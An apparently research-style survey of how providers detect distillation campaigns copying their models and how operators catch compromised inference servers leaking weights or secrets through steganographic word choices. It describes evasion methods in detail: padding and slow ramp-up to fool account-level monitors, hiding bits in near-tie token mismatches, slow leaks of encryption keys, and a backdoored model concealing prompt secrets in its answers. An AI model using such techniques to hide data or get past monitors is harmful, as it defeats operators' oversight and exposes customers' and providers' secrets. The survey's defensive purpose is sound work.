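Anthropic relied heavily on evidence linking accounts to each other. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical traffic patterns and coordinated their timing. Anthropic also compared IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

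The content of the queries helped Anthropic detect the copying once it compared many accounts. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might write that, but Anthropic saw similar prompts tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Anthropic does not report how many honest accounts its classifiers flag, how many campaigns they miss, or whether the 16 million exchanges include the unrelated requests that the proxy service mixed in. The report is good evidence that large campaigns happen and that a provider can find some of them, but it gives no detection rate to compare with the research. A more careful copyist could avoid some of the mistakes that exposed these campaigns, such as sharing a payment method.

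### Reports from other companies and US agencies

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini models. Gemini normally summarises its reasoning, and the attackers tried to make it reveal the full version in the user's language. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time but gives no error rates.

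OpenAI made its accusation in a memo to a US congressional committee the same month. According to a Reuters article by Seetharaman and Arámburo, OpenAI said in the memo that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reached its models through "obfuscated third-party routers". Just Security quotes another passage, in which OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect the models' outputs automatically.

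These companies compete with the ones they accuse, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They also have difficulty telling copyists from customers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that honest users have good reasons to use every common prompting method it lists.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes later campaigns in more detail. The table lists three for which Anthropic reports the number of both exchanges and accounts.

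| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

Alibaba's campaign, which totalled over 151 million exchanges between May and July, should have been the easiest to notice. Its accounts were very busy, and every request contained the same prompt telling Claude to write out its reasoning. But when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

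Moonshot's campaign was much harder to recognise from its queries, because real people had written them. Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model, and saved some of the exchanges for training. Xiaomi also sent its users' conversations to Claude, but did not show the users Claude's answers.

In April, the White House accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a similar accusation in a joint advisory. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the allegations, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese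 AI firms*.

The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, so at least one of the dates or model names is probably wrong.

The agencies describe companies sending requests through several cloud providers and resellers, and switching automatically to another route when a provider blocks the first. Each provider then sees only part of the campaign, so the agencies recommend that providers share what they find. The agencies also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions that carry far more traffic than one customer would normally send.

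Another recommendation is to slightly alter the answers given to suspected copyists, making them less useful for training. The Next Web objects that every false positive would be an ordinary customer who receives worse answers without knowing it. In the earlier example of a provider with a million accounts, this would happen to about 105 customers for each real copyist.

### Is distillation theft?

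Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that US law does not treat distillation as theft, although Google Threat Intelligence Group calls it a form of intellectual property theft. A copyist never obtains the model's weights or code. Copyright can protect the code, but distillation does not copy it, and the model's answers lack the human author that copyright requires. Distillation also does not by itself copy a patented invention. Trade secret law covers only information that its owner tries to keep secret, but anyone with an account can get ordinary answers.

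Copying usually breaks the provider's terms of service. Sokhansanj notes that since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, breaking those terms is generally not enough to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against computer intrusion. Using a false identity to regain access after the provider has cut it off might violate the Act.

One step of this argument has weakened since Sokhansanj published it in July. He accepted that the trade secret question would be different if copyists could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but he saw no evidence that they could. In September, Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained it. Claude returns a coded reference in place of its hidden reasoning, and the two companies put these references into new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. This is Anthropic's own account, and a court might still reject the trade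 secret claim.

The legal argument also affects what a provider should look for, because the conduct most likely to be illegal is opening accounts under false identities, which an account's queries may not reveal.

### Watching groups of accounts

Khilar asked what a provider could learn from queries alone if a copyist hid every shared address, payment method and other link between its accounts. Khilar placed simulated campaigns among real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and treated each internet address as an account. In the main tests, a campaign sent about 1,640 queries a week from 50 accounts, or about 33 per account, to match ordinary accounts.

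Khilar's monitor looks for accounts that depart from normal traffic in the same direction. It first turns each account's queries into a vector that summarises their topics. It adjusts the vector for what users asked in the previous four weeks, so that an account does not stand out for asking about popular subjects. It then compares each pair of accounts, a and b, using their vectors y, which have r components:

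C(a, b) = (y_a · y_b) / r

This number is large when both accounts have moved far from normal traffic in the same direction. From the table of all such numbers, the monitor calculates the strongest shared pattern (the top eigenvector) and selects the fewest accounts that carry half of its weight. It gives this group a "two-scale" score:

score = log(concentration at a coarse scale) − log(concentration at a fine scale)

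A group scores high if its queries cluster around a broad topic without being near-copies of each other. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold based on past weeks.

An attacker can weaken this version by padding, which means mixing ordinary prompts into each account's queries. When half the prompts were padding, detection of a campaign that used generated maths problems fell from 85% to between 21% and 24%. Padding makes each account's departure from normal traffic smaller, but leaves its direction about the same. Khilar therefore built a second version, called hollowed selection, which subtracts the week's average from each vector and then compares only directions:

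R(a, b) = (y_a · y_b) / (|y_a| |y_b|) for two different accounts, and 0 for an account compared with itself

For example, if two accounts' vectors both have length 10 and point the same way, the product in the first formula is 100. If padding halves both lengths, the product falls to 25, but R stays at 1. In real traffic, random variation lowers R. Setting each account's comparison with itself to zero also prevents one honest user who asks only about chemistry homework from dominating the result.

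A third version, multi-outlier selection, scores up to 20 possible groups and keeps the highest score.

### The test on 17 later weeks

Khilar had repeatedly adjusted these designs after seeing results on the same 24 weeks of conversations, so those results were probably too favourable. To correct for this, Khilar stopped changing the designs and ran them once on 17 later weeks, with thresholds meant to give a 1% false-positive rate. The table shows how often each version raised an alarm.

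| What the traffic contained | Two-scale | Hollowed | Multi-outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users only | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Campaign of generated maths problems | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same campaign, half padding | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign of real maths prompts among other real prompts | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Campaign of random real prompts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honest group running a maths test from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
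| Honest group running a maths test from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

The extra test changed the ranking of the designs. Multi-outlier selection caught 36–42% of padded campaigns in the earlier weeks but none in the later ones. Hollowed selection continued to catch padded campaigns in the later weeks, and it caught 89% of them when Khilar used a different language model to produce the vectors.

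These results come from conditions that favour the monitor. The copyist's accounts made up 14–50% of the accounts in each test, whereas 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. When their share was between 0.4% and 2.5%, no version had both a low false-positive rate and a useful detection rate. The two-scale version still scored the copyist's accounts above the threshold when Khilar specified which accounts were the copyist's, but without that information it picked the wrong group.

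This suggests combining query monitoring with the kind of evidence Anthropic used. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method found 96–100% of the campaign's full set in groups of up to 10,000 accounts. That test assumed the provider knew the campaign's size and could set an ideal threshold, so a real provider would probably do worse.

A copyist can also make a campaign harder to detect by growing it slowly during the weeks used to set the threshold. This reduced the detection rate from 98% to 32% for hollowed selection and from 89% to zero for multi-outlier selection. The threshold is the score that only 1% of past results exceed, so once the campaign accounts for more than 1% of those results, its own scores begin to set the threshold.

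### Coordinated changes of topic

The honest groups in the table often set off the monitor because it detects coordinated changes of topic, not copying itself.

The monitor responds when several accounts move together towards a topic that is rare in normal traffic, whatever their reason. Khilar had expected the two-scale score to respond to a feature of generated training data, which tends to cover one subject with few near-duplicates. But in the experiments, the monitor caught campaigns that used human-written maths questions more often (94%) than those that used generated ones (79%), and adding rephrased or repeated questions made little difference.

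A better score cannot fully solve this problem. Khilar proves that if honest groups whose queries look exactly like the campaign's appear in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share α of honest weeks, then the detection rate can be at most α/π. For example, if such groups appear in 10% of weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1%, the monitor can catch the campaign at most 10% of the time. A monitor that caught it more often would also flag the honest groups more often, pushing the false alarm rate above 1%.

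### What a hidden copyist gains

A copyist who avoids detection by asking mostly useless questions gains little. To measure how much each campaign would gain, Khilar trained a small "student" model on the questions and answers the campaign would have collected, then tested it on school maths problems. The student had 360 million parameters and solved 3.5% of the problems before this training. The table shows its improvement after 3,000 queries.

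| Campaign | Gain in percentage points | How often hollowed selection caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Generated maths problems | 10.4 | 100% |
| The same, half padding | 7.6 | 57% |
| Maths problems rewritten in the style of real users | 4.4 | Escaped detection in the earlier weeks |
| Real maths prompts among other real prompts | 2.2 | 4% |

The campaigns that escaped every version of the monitor kept at most 42% of the full gain. They had too few questions that were both useful and typical of real users. Another language model rewrote the problems, but a classifier could easily tell most of the rewritten versions from real prompts. After Khilar selected and reweighted them to match real prompts more closely, they were worth only about 151 distinct questions.

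Mathematics limits such a copyist further if the provider already knows which accounts to watch. Let p be the share of honest prompts that are useful to the copyist, and n the number of queries it sends. To stay hidden from the best possible monitor with a false-positive rate of α, it can add only about this many useful queries to those that ordinary users would have sent anyway:

extra useful queries ≈ √(2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α))

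About 1.5% of the WildChat prompts concerned maths. At that rate, about 291 of the 19,680 queries that 50 accounts would send over twelve weeks would be maths questions. With α at 1%, the copyist could add about 51 more. Sending four times as many queries in total would only double the number of maths questions the copyist could add.

The results were very different for a student model that already had the skill. A stronger small model gained 9.8 points from 100 maths prompts and nothing more from 900, because it was only learning how to format its answers. Padded and natural-looking prompts worked equally well for it, so disguising the prompts did not reduce the copyist's gains. The companies that Anthropic accuses already have strong models, but they wanted skills such as completing long programming tasks, where they may have had more to learn. It is unclear which case fits them better.

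The student's gains are also uncertain. Khilar trained each student only twice, and the gains from the hidden campaigns were 4 to 18 extra problems solved out of 400. The answers came from existing datasets and recorded conversations, not from a live model that a company was trying to copy.

Even a prompt alarm may come too late to prevent much of the copying. The monitor usually caught the campaign of generated maths problems in the first week, but by then the campaign had sent 1,640 queries. That was enough for the student to gain 8.8 points, more than half of the 15.9 points it gained from 10,000 queries.

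### Copying through real users

Moonshot's customers supplied it with plenty of realistic questions. If forwarded requests have the same distribution as those of ordinary customers, no monitor that looks only at queries can tell them apart. Khilar did not simulate this kind of relay and calls doing so the most important remaining experiment.

A relay may leave traces. One account might mix several people's conversations, or the company might forward only certain kinds of request. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek selected users of particular coding tools and sent their requests to Claude, which could give the relaying accounts an unusually high share of programming requests.

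A company can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model. Anthropic reports that SenseTime trained on transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that pass customers' requests to Claude. The model's provider would see only the original customers' queries, so no query monitor could identify the company that later bought the answers.

Khilar also suggests that a provider slow down a flagged group of accounts at random times and check whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this test caught every campaign that reassigned its work, as the US agencies say real campaigns do. But it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts in 82–98% of tests, and it would take twelve weeks.

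### A limit on defences that only observe queries

Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) considers whether any defence that analyses only a client's queries could provably prevent copying. Such a defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches copyists and stops them from reconstructing the model. Blocking every client, for example, would be sound but not complete.

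A defence can have both properties if the model is hard enough to learn. If the defence accepts only queries that look like a random sample of honest traffic, a copyist has to learn the model from ordinary examples. Computer scientists believe that some mathematical functions cannot be learned efficiently this way.

Karchmer's main result is that this approach fails for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute. A decision tree asks a series of simple questions about the input to reach its answer, and "polynomial-size" means it does not grow too quickly as the number of inputs increases. For these models, no efficient defence that meets a basic form of completeness can also be sound.

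The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is very hard. The task is to find a secret set of positions in a string of bits. The solver receives many random strings and is told whether each has an odd or even number of 1s in the secret positions, but some of these answers are wrong. Ordinary algebra is enough when all the answers are correct, but nobody knows a fast method when some are wrong. Karchmer uses a strong version of the assumption, which rules out even some methods much slower than those normally considered efficient.

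The attack in the proof builds on "covert learning", which Canetti and Karchmer introduced in 2021. The copyist gives its queries a hidden structure that helps it interpret the answers. An efficient monitor can't tell these queries from honest ones without solving a problem that is assumed to be too hard for it. The copyist can choose all its queries in advance and does not need to know how the defence works.

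This limit differs in kind from the earlier one based on total variation distance. The copyist's queries may be distributed quite differently from honest ones, and a monitor with unlimited computing time might detect the difference, but no efficient monitor can.

Karchmer also extends the attack to honest traffic whose input variables are independent but not necessarily evenly distributed. This extension covers only juntas, which are functions that depend on a few of their inputs. The number of relevant inputs can grow only logarithmically with the total, so a model with 1,000 inputs might depend on about ten.

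The theorem does not cover large language models. They are not known to be equivalent to small decision trees, and the words in a sentence depend heavily on each other, so queries built from independent pieces would be gibberish. Under its assumptions, the theorem does rule out a method that protects every kind of model, since that would include decision trees. It does not rule out a defence designed specifically for language models, or one that also uses payment records, network addresses and identity checks.

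## Can a compromised server be caught leaking data in its answers?

An operator can catch many of these leaks by regenerating some of the server's answers on a trusted machine and comparing the text. The method works best against leaks fast enough to steal a whole model, but an attacker who leaks data slowly may still get a password out.

An attacker who controls the serving process can hide weights, passwords or customers' prompts in the wording of ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. For example, "cold" and "chilly" are both plausible after "The weather was". If the attacker makes one word stand for 0 and the other for 1, an accomplice with an ordinary account can read the hidden bits. A filter that looks for strings of digits or improbable wording would catch a careless attacker but miss one who uses only words to which the model assigns high probability.

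### Rerunning an answer with the same seed

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The server then adds randomness so that the same prompt doesn't always get the same answer. The randomness comes from a generator that produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed, so the model, the prompt and the seed together determine the token at each position.

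vLLM does this with a method called the Gumbel-max trick. It uses the seed to draw a random number, g, for each token, and picks the token with the highest total:

total = logit / T + g

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the randomness matters. The table shows a made-up example with T = 1.

| Next word | Logit | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
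| chilly | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| grim | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With this seed, the server should send "chilly", which leads "cold" by a margin of 0.5. If it sends "cold" instead, it hasn't followed the procedure, though a reader wouldn't notice.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed a replay verification system that looks for such departures. It works as follows:

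1. A trusted system commits to a seed for each request, so the server can't change it later. The gateway to the outside world logs the prompt, the seed, the answer, and the versions of the model and code.
2. An isolated verification server picks logged answers at random.
3. It feeds the prompt and the whole served answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass. This gives the logits at every position, each based on the served text up to that point.
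4. It adds the random numbers from the seed, works out the prescribed token at each position, and compares it with the token that the server sent.

In the third step, the verification server runs the model on the served text instead of writing its own answer. If it wrote its own, one different word would change everything after it, and the two texts could no longer be compared position by position. Using the served text also takes less compute, because the model can process all the positions at once. Rinberg and colleagues put the throughput at 3 to 10 times that of writing an answer. If a rerun takes a fifth as much compute as the original answer, rerunning 5% of answers adds about 1% to the total compute.

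Random selection can find a leak that affects only a small share of traffic, provided the verification server can recognise the answers that carry hidden data. If 1% of answers carry it, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100.

### Harmless mismatches

Honest servers also produce mismatches, because computers round numbers. As a result, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many requests it is handling at once. A difference of 0.001 would not matter in the example above, where the margin is 0.5, but it could change which total is highest if the top two were 2.8000 and 2.7995.

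In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that more than 98% of tokens matched when an honest provider and a verifier used the same seed. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that changing only the number of requests processed together altered 0.3–1.3% of tokens. Because an answer contains hundreds of tokens, even these small rates can affect many honest answers. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) measured mismatches in 0.40–1.75% of tokens on four models, which put at least one mismatch in 41–87% of honest answers. An alarm on every mismatch would therefore raise too many false alarms to be useful.

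The margin helps to separate honest mismatches from suspicious ones. In the same tests, 10–40% of tokens with the narrowest margins were mismatches, compared with fewer than 0.1% of those with the widest. Rounding is therefore a poor explanation for a mismatch at a wide margin but a good one at a near-tie, so an attacker could hide leaked data in mismatches at near-ties.

### A limit on what any attacker can hide

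Rinberg and colleagues describe the problem as a game. The attacker has an encoder on the server and a decoder outside, and can give them a shared code in advance. The encoder receives n random bits, which stand for the stolen weights, and writes an answer. A warden that has the seed inspects the answer. The attacker wins if the warden lets the answer through and the decoder recovers all n bits. The warden is secure if it rarely flags honest answers and no attacker does much better than guessing, which succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ.

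This leads to a limit that does not depend on the attacker's code. If the warden would accept only one token at some position, the attacker can't convey anything there. A choice between two acceptable tokens conveys at most one bit, and a choice among eight at most three. In general, where Aₜ is the set of tokens the warden would accept at position t:

hidden bits in an answer ≤ sum over all positions of log₂(number of tokens in Aₜ)

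The warden decides what to accept by estimating how likely it is that rounding differences caused the served token to be chosen. If this likelihood is above a threshold, it labels the token "safe". Otherwise, it labels the token "suspicious" if the model's raw logits rank it near the top, and "dangerous" if they don't. With a cutoff at rank 8, Rinberg and colleagues count a suspicious token as three hidden bits and a dangerous one as about 16 bits, the equivalent of a free choice from the whole vocabulary.

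The tests covered four models, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the channel. That is less than about 0.08 bits per token, or at most one hidden bit every 12 or 13 tokens.

The limit could be tighter if the accomplice did not know the seed. In these experiments, only about 2% of positions had more than one acceptable token. If each of those positions had two acceptable tokens, the attacker could send about 0.02 bits per token. The proof also requires that each token's random numbers depend on the text so far, and that the server has little time to search for favourable answers. Rinberg and colleagues call this a simplified model because an attacker might find prompts that produce more near-ties.

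### What the operator has to trust

These limits hold only if several other parts of the system are secure. The log must contain exactly what left the facility, and the attacker must not be able to edit it afterwards. The attacker must also be unable to predict which answers the verification server will check, or it could hide data only in the unchecked ones. Every outgoing message must answer an incoming one, and the server must have no side channel, such as encoding data in the timing of its replies.

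The study's threat model lets outside users control seeds, which conflicts with an appendix's requirement that the attacker can neither choose nor influence them. The appendix's requirement is better justified, because an attacker who can pick the seed can try many until one produces the words they want, and those words will then pass the check.

The verification server needs protection too, since an attacker who broke into one server may try the other. It doesn't need to be fast, so it can run simple code that rarely changes, or an old version from before the break-in. The operator can also block it from sending out anything except its verdicts, and could run several verification servers, each managed by a different team.

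Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose hardware that would make it harder to falsify the log or leak data through side channels, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Taps on every cable leaving a data centre would compute hashes, short codes that change if the data changes, so a record substituted later would not match. A gateway would remove hidden signals in timing and in network headers. They describe a design and estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

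Even with better hardware, replay would miss a leak that someone has trained into the model itself, because the trusted copy would produce the same leaking answer. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) considers a bank that installs an open model which someone has trained to take secrets from its prompts and hide them in its public answers. Replay could expose this only if the bank had a clean copy of the model for comparison.

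### From one day to 200 days

Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a 1 TB model on a service with "1000Gb" of traffic per day. They say verification extends the time needed to steal the model from about one day to more than 200 days.

The abbreviation "Gb" normally means gigabits. A thousand gigabits is 125 gigabytes, and at that much traffic per day, stealing the 1 TB model would take eight days even without verification. The example's figures are consistent if the daily traffic is 1,000 gigabytes. The attacker could then send the whole model in one day without verification. With verification, the attacker could send only 0.5% of that traffic, or 5 gigabytes per day, and the theft would take 200 days.

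The calculation also treats every byte of traffic as a byte of stolen data. A token conveys at most about 16 bits, or two bytes, but takes up around four bytes as English text. If the 1,000 gigabytes are text, they contain about 250 billion tokens, and the theft takes two days without verification and 400 days with it, which is still a 200-fold slowdown. Both estimates assume that the attacker controls every server. If the attacker controlled only a tenth of them, the theft would take ten times as long.

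The 200-fold figure also overstates the benefit of verification because it compares verification with no defence. An attacker who used all 16 bits per token would be sending random tokens, which even a crude filter would notice. An attacker who wants readable answers must send fewer bits per token. If readable text could carry one bit per token, a limit of 0.08 bits would slow the theft about 12-fold. The limit in bits per token is therefore more informative than the slowdown.

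Kezins (2026) found that the slowdown fell to between 60-fold and 118-fold when the attacker also chose the prompts (*Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*).

The study's abstract gives a false-positive rate of less than 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The charts show the rate in percent, so the researchers probably meant 0.01%. The difference matters because the rate is per token. If errors were independent, a rate of 1% would put at least one falsely flagged token in 99% of 500-token answers, compared with about 5% at a rate of 0.01%. Even at the lower rate, an operator who reran a million such answers a day would get false flags in nearly 49,000 of them.

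Rinberg and colleagues leave it to the operator to decide how many flagged tokens should raise an alarm.

### Combining evidence from many answers

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues designed a test for that decision. It updates a score after every answer, and the chance that it ever raises a false alarm stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs.

The test looks at whole answers. For each one, it asks whether there was at least one mismatch at a position with a margin of b or more. It sets A to 1 if there was and to 0 if not. From a set of honest answers, it has already calculated q, a cautious upper bound on how often this event occurs in honest traffic. The evidence, M, starts at 1 and changes after each answer:

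new M = old M × (1 + λ(A − q))

Here λ is like the size of a bet that the event will occur. It must be set before the answer is seen, to a value from 0 to 0.5/q, inclusive.

Suppose there is only one type of event, q is 0.05, and the bet is at its cap of 0.5/0.05 = 10. An answer with the event multiplies the evidence by 1 + 10 × 0.95 = 10.5. An answer without it multiplies the evidence by 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Two events in a row bring the evidence to about 110, and three bring it to about 1,158, past the alarm threshold of 200.

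On an honest server, the evidence does not grow on average. If the event occurs in exactly 5% of answers, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1. More generally, if the true rate is r, the average multiplier is 1 + λ(r − q), which is at most 1 when r ≤ q.

The guarantee follows from Ville's inequality. If a gambler starts with $1, plays only fair or unfavourable games, and stops on reaching $200, their average holdings can never exceed $1. If the chance of reaching $200 were more than 1 in 200, that outcome alone would push the average above $1. Likewise, evidence that starts at 1 has at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 200 on an honest server. Calibration also has up to a 0.5% chance of setting q too low, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

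The size of the bet affects only how quickly the test detects an attack. The best bet against an attack that produces the event at rate r is (r − q)/(q(1 − q)), and the test estimates r from earlier answers. If an attack raised the rate from q = 5% to r = 30%, the best bet would be about 5.3. Each answer with the event would then multiply the evidence by 6, and each answer without it by 0.74. The evidence would typically reach 200 after about 16 answers.

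Nobody knows in advance which margin will best reveal an attack, so the test keeps separate evidence for seven margins and averages the seven values. The evidence for a single margin would have to reach 1,400 to set off the alarm alone.

The amount of calibration data limits how sensitive the test can be. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set their bounds using 125 honest answers for each model. With so few, q can't be lower than about 5.6%, even for an event that never occurred during calibration. More data would lower that minimum and allow larger bets on rare events.

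### Attackers with and without the seed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two attackers. One could see the model's logits but not the seed, so it had to choose tokens without knowing which one the seed prescribed. The other knew the seed and chose a different token only when it was nearly tied with the prescribed one, where a mismatch looks like a rounding difference. The table shows the median number of answers before the alarm for the attacker without the seed. For the attacker with the seed, it shows the share of attacks detected within 250 answers, at three leak rates in bits per token.

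| Model | Without the seed: answers before the alarm | With the seed: slowest leak | With the seed: middle rate | With the seed: fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% at 0.007 | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

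The attacker without the seed leaked 0.10–0.18 bits per token, and the test detected every one of these attacks. It raised no false alarms on honest traffic.

Results against the attacker with the seed depended on the model. OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B produced three to four times as many honest mismatches as the other two, including more at wide margins. This raised the bounds on honest behaviour and gave the attacker more room to leak data undetected. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, and a rounding difference may change which parts they use. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that this design is the cause.

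Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried Rinberg and colleagues' three labels, raising an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. This rule missed every attack by the attacker without the seed and raised a false alarm on every stream of honest answers. The attacker used only tokens that the model ranked highly, so the warden labelled the resulting mismatches "suspicious" at worst. In honest traffic, the random numbers sometimes select a low-ranked token, and a rounding difference there can produce a "dangerous" mismatch. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified when to raise an alarm, so Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose this rule themselves. Counting "suspicious" tokens might have worked better.

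The experiment was small. For each model, the researchers built 1,000 test streams by resampling the same 250 answers, so the streams are not independent trials. The false-alarm guarantee also assumes that customers keep sending the same mix of prompts to the same software. A new product feature or software update could break that assumption, and the operator would then have to recalibrate at a time when they were certain the server was clean.

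An attacker who fully controls the server will probably find the seed unless the operator keeps it out of the serving process, for example by choosing tokens in a separate, isolated program. Both test attacks also relied on an accomplice who received the probabilities of the leading tokens along with the text. Withholding these probabilities would block both decoders, but an attacker could design a slower code that needs only the text.

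### Why slow leaks still endanger small secrets

The fastest leak that escaped detection on Qwen3-30B-A3B carried 0.030 bits per token. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model through a service that sends 250 billion tokens a day would take nearly three years, by which time the model would probably be out of date.

By contrast, leaking a 256-bit encryption key at the same rate would take about 8,400 tokens, or 30 answers of the average length in the test. Even at the slowest rate in the table for this model, 0.007 bits per token, the key could leak in about 135 answers, well within the 250 that the test examined without raising an alarm. A stolen key can be as valuable as the model if it unlocks a backup of the weights.

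An alarm may also come too late. The attacker without the seed set off the alarm on Qwen3-30B-A3B after a median of 14 answers, but by then it could have sent about 470 bits, nearly enough for two such keys. This assumes that the operator reruns every answer. If the operator reruns only 1%, the server will have sent about 1,400 answers by the time 14 are checked.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest that an operator could hold each answer until it passes verification, and generate a new one if it fails. This would stop obvious leaks but delay answers for every customer. It would not stop an attacker who keeps mismatches within the range that an uncompromised server produces. It is safer to keep small secrets off the model server.

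### Activation fingerprints

A provider can also send the verifier short fingerprints of the model's activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers the model produces as it processes a token. Karvonen and colleagues compute each fingerprint by multiplying the activations by a random matrix that the provider and the verifier share. The verifier runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model, computes its own fingerprints, and measures the distance between the two sets.

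Fingerprints reveal changes to the model much faster than tokens do, because activations change even when the chosen token stays the same. To recognise a model whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits, Karvonen and colleagues needed about 300 tokens when they compared only the tokens, and 2 when they compared fingerprints.

The fingerprints are small. *TOPLOC* (2025), an earlier method, needs less than a thousandth of the storage that full activations would take. Karvonen and colleagues' version is smaller, using 7.25 bytes per token compared with *TOPLOC*'s 32 in one difficult comparison between two types of GPU. On matching hardware, less than half a byte per token was enough.

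However, fingerprints on their own can't rule out the leaks in this section, because they show that the right model processed the text but not that the model generated it. A compromised server could write any text, run the correct model over it, and submit fingerprints that match perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend combining fingerprints with token comparison.

### Cryptographic proofs

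A cryptographic proof lets someone check a computation without repeating it or having the model's weights. In a zero-knowledge proof, the checker also learns nothing about the weights except that the computation was correct.

In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues considered such proofs too computationally demanding for production. In tests reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM, a leading system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The same paper describes a method that needs much less computation. It commits to all the activations in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals only some of them for checking.

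Proofs have since become much faster. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) generated a proof for a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM after adjusting for model size and text length. A proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, or about $16 per million.

Sable covers the whole answer, including the random choice of each token from a fixed seed, so a server could not swap one plausible word for another. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable is therefore unsuitable when the weights must be kept secret from whoever receives the proofs.

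FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg compares with Sable, hides the weights. It proves about 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU for a model with 400 billion parameters. It does not check the random choice of tokens, so it could not detect a leak through that choice. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs for commercial services. These proofs need about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or nearly 13 TB for a 400-billion-parameter model.

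Another way to save money is to prove only part of the computation. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divided a run of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 pieces. The server had to commit to the values passing between all the pieces before it learned which pieces it would prove. It then proved the first, the last and three others chosen at random, which took 21 minutes. A single false piece in the middle had a 1.9% chance of being among the three. An auditor would need 160 independent audits of the same fault for a 95% chance of finding it.

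The table compares the main methods.

| Method | Cost | What a successful check establishes | Does the checker need the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of tokens | One pass of the model per checked answer | The words match the seed, apart from differences that rounding could explain | Yes |
| Activation fingerprints | The same pass, plus a few bytes per token or less | The right model processed this text | Yes |
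| Sable | 41–50 times the cost of running the model | The model and seed produced exactly this answer | No |
| FlashProve | One GPU for every 111 tokens per second | The model's computation was correct, but not the random choice of words | No |

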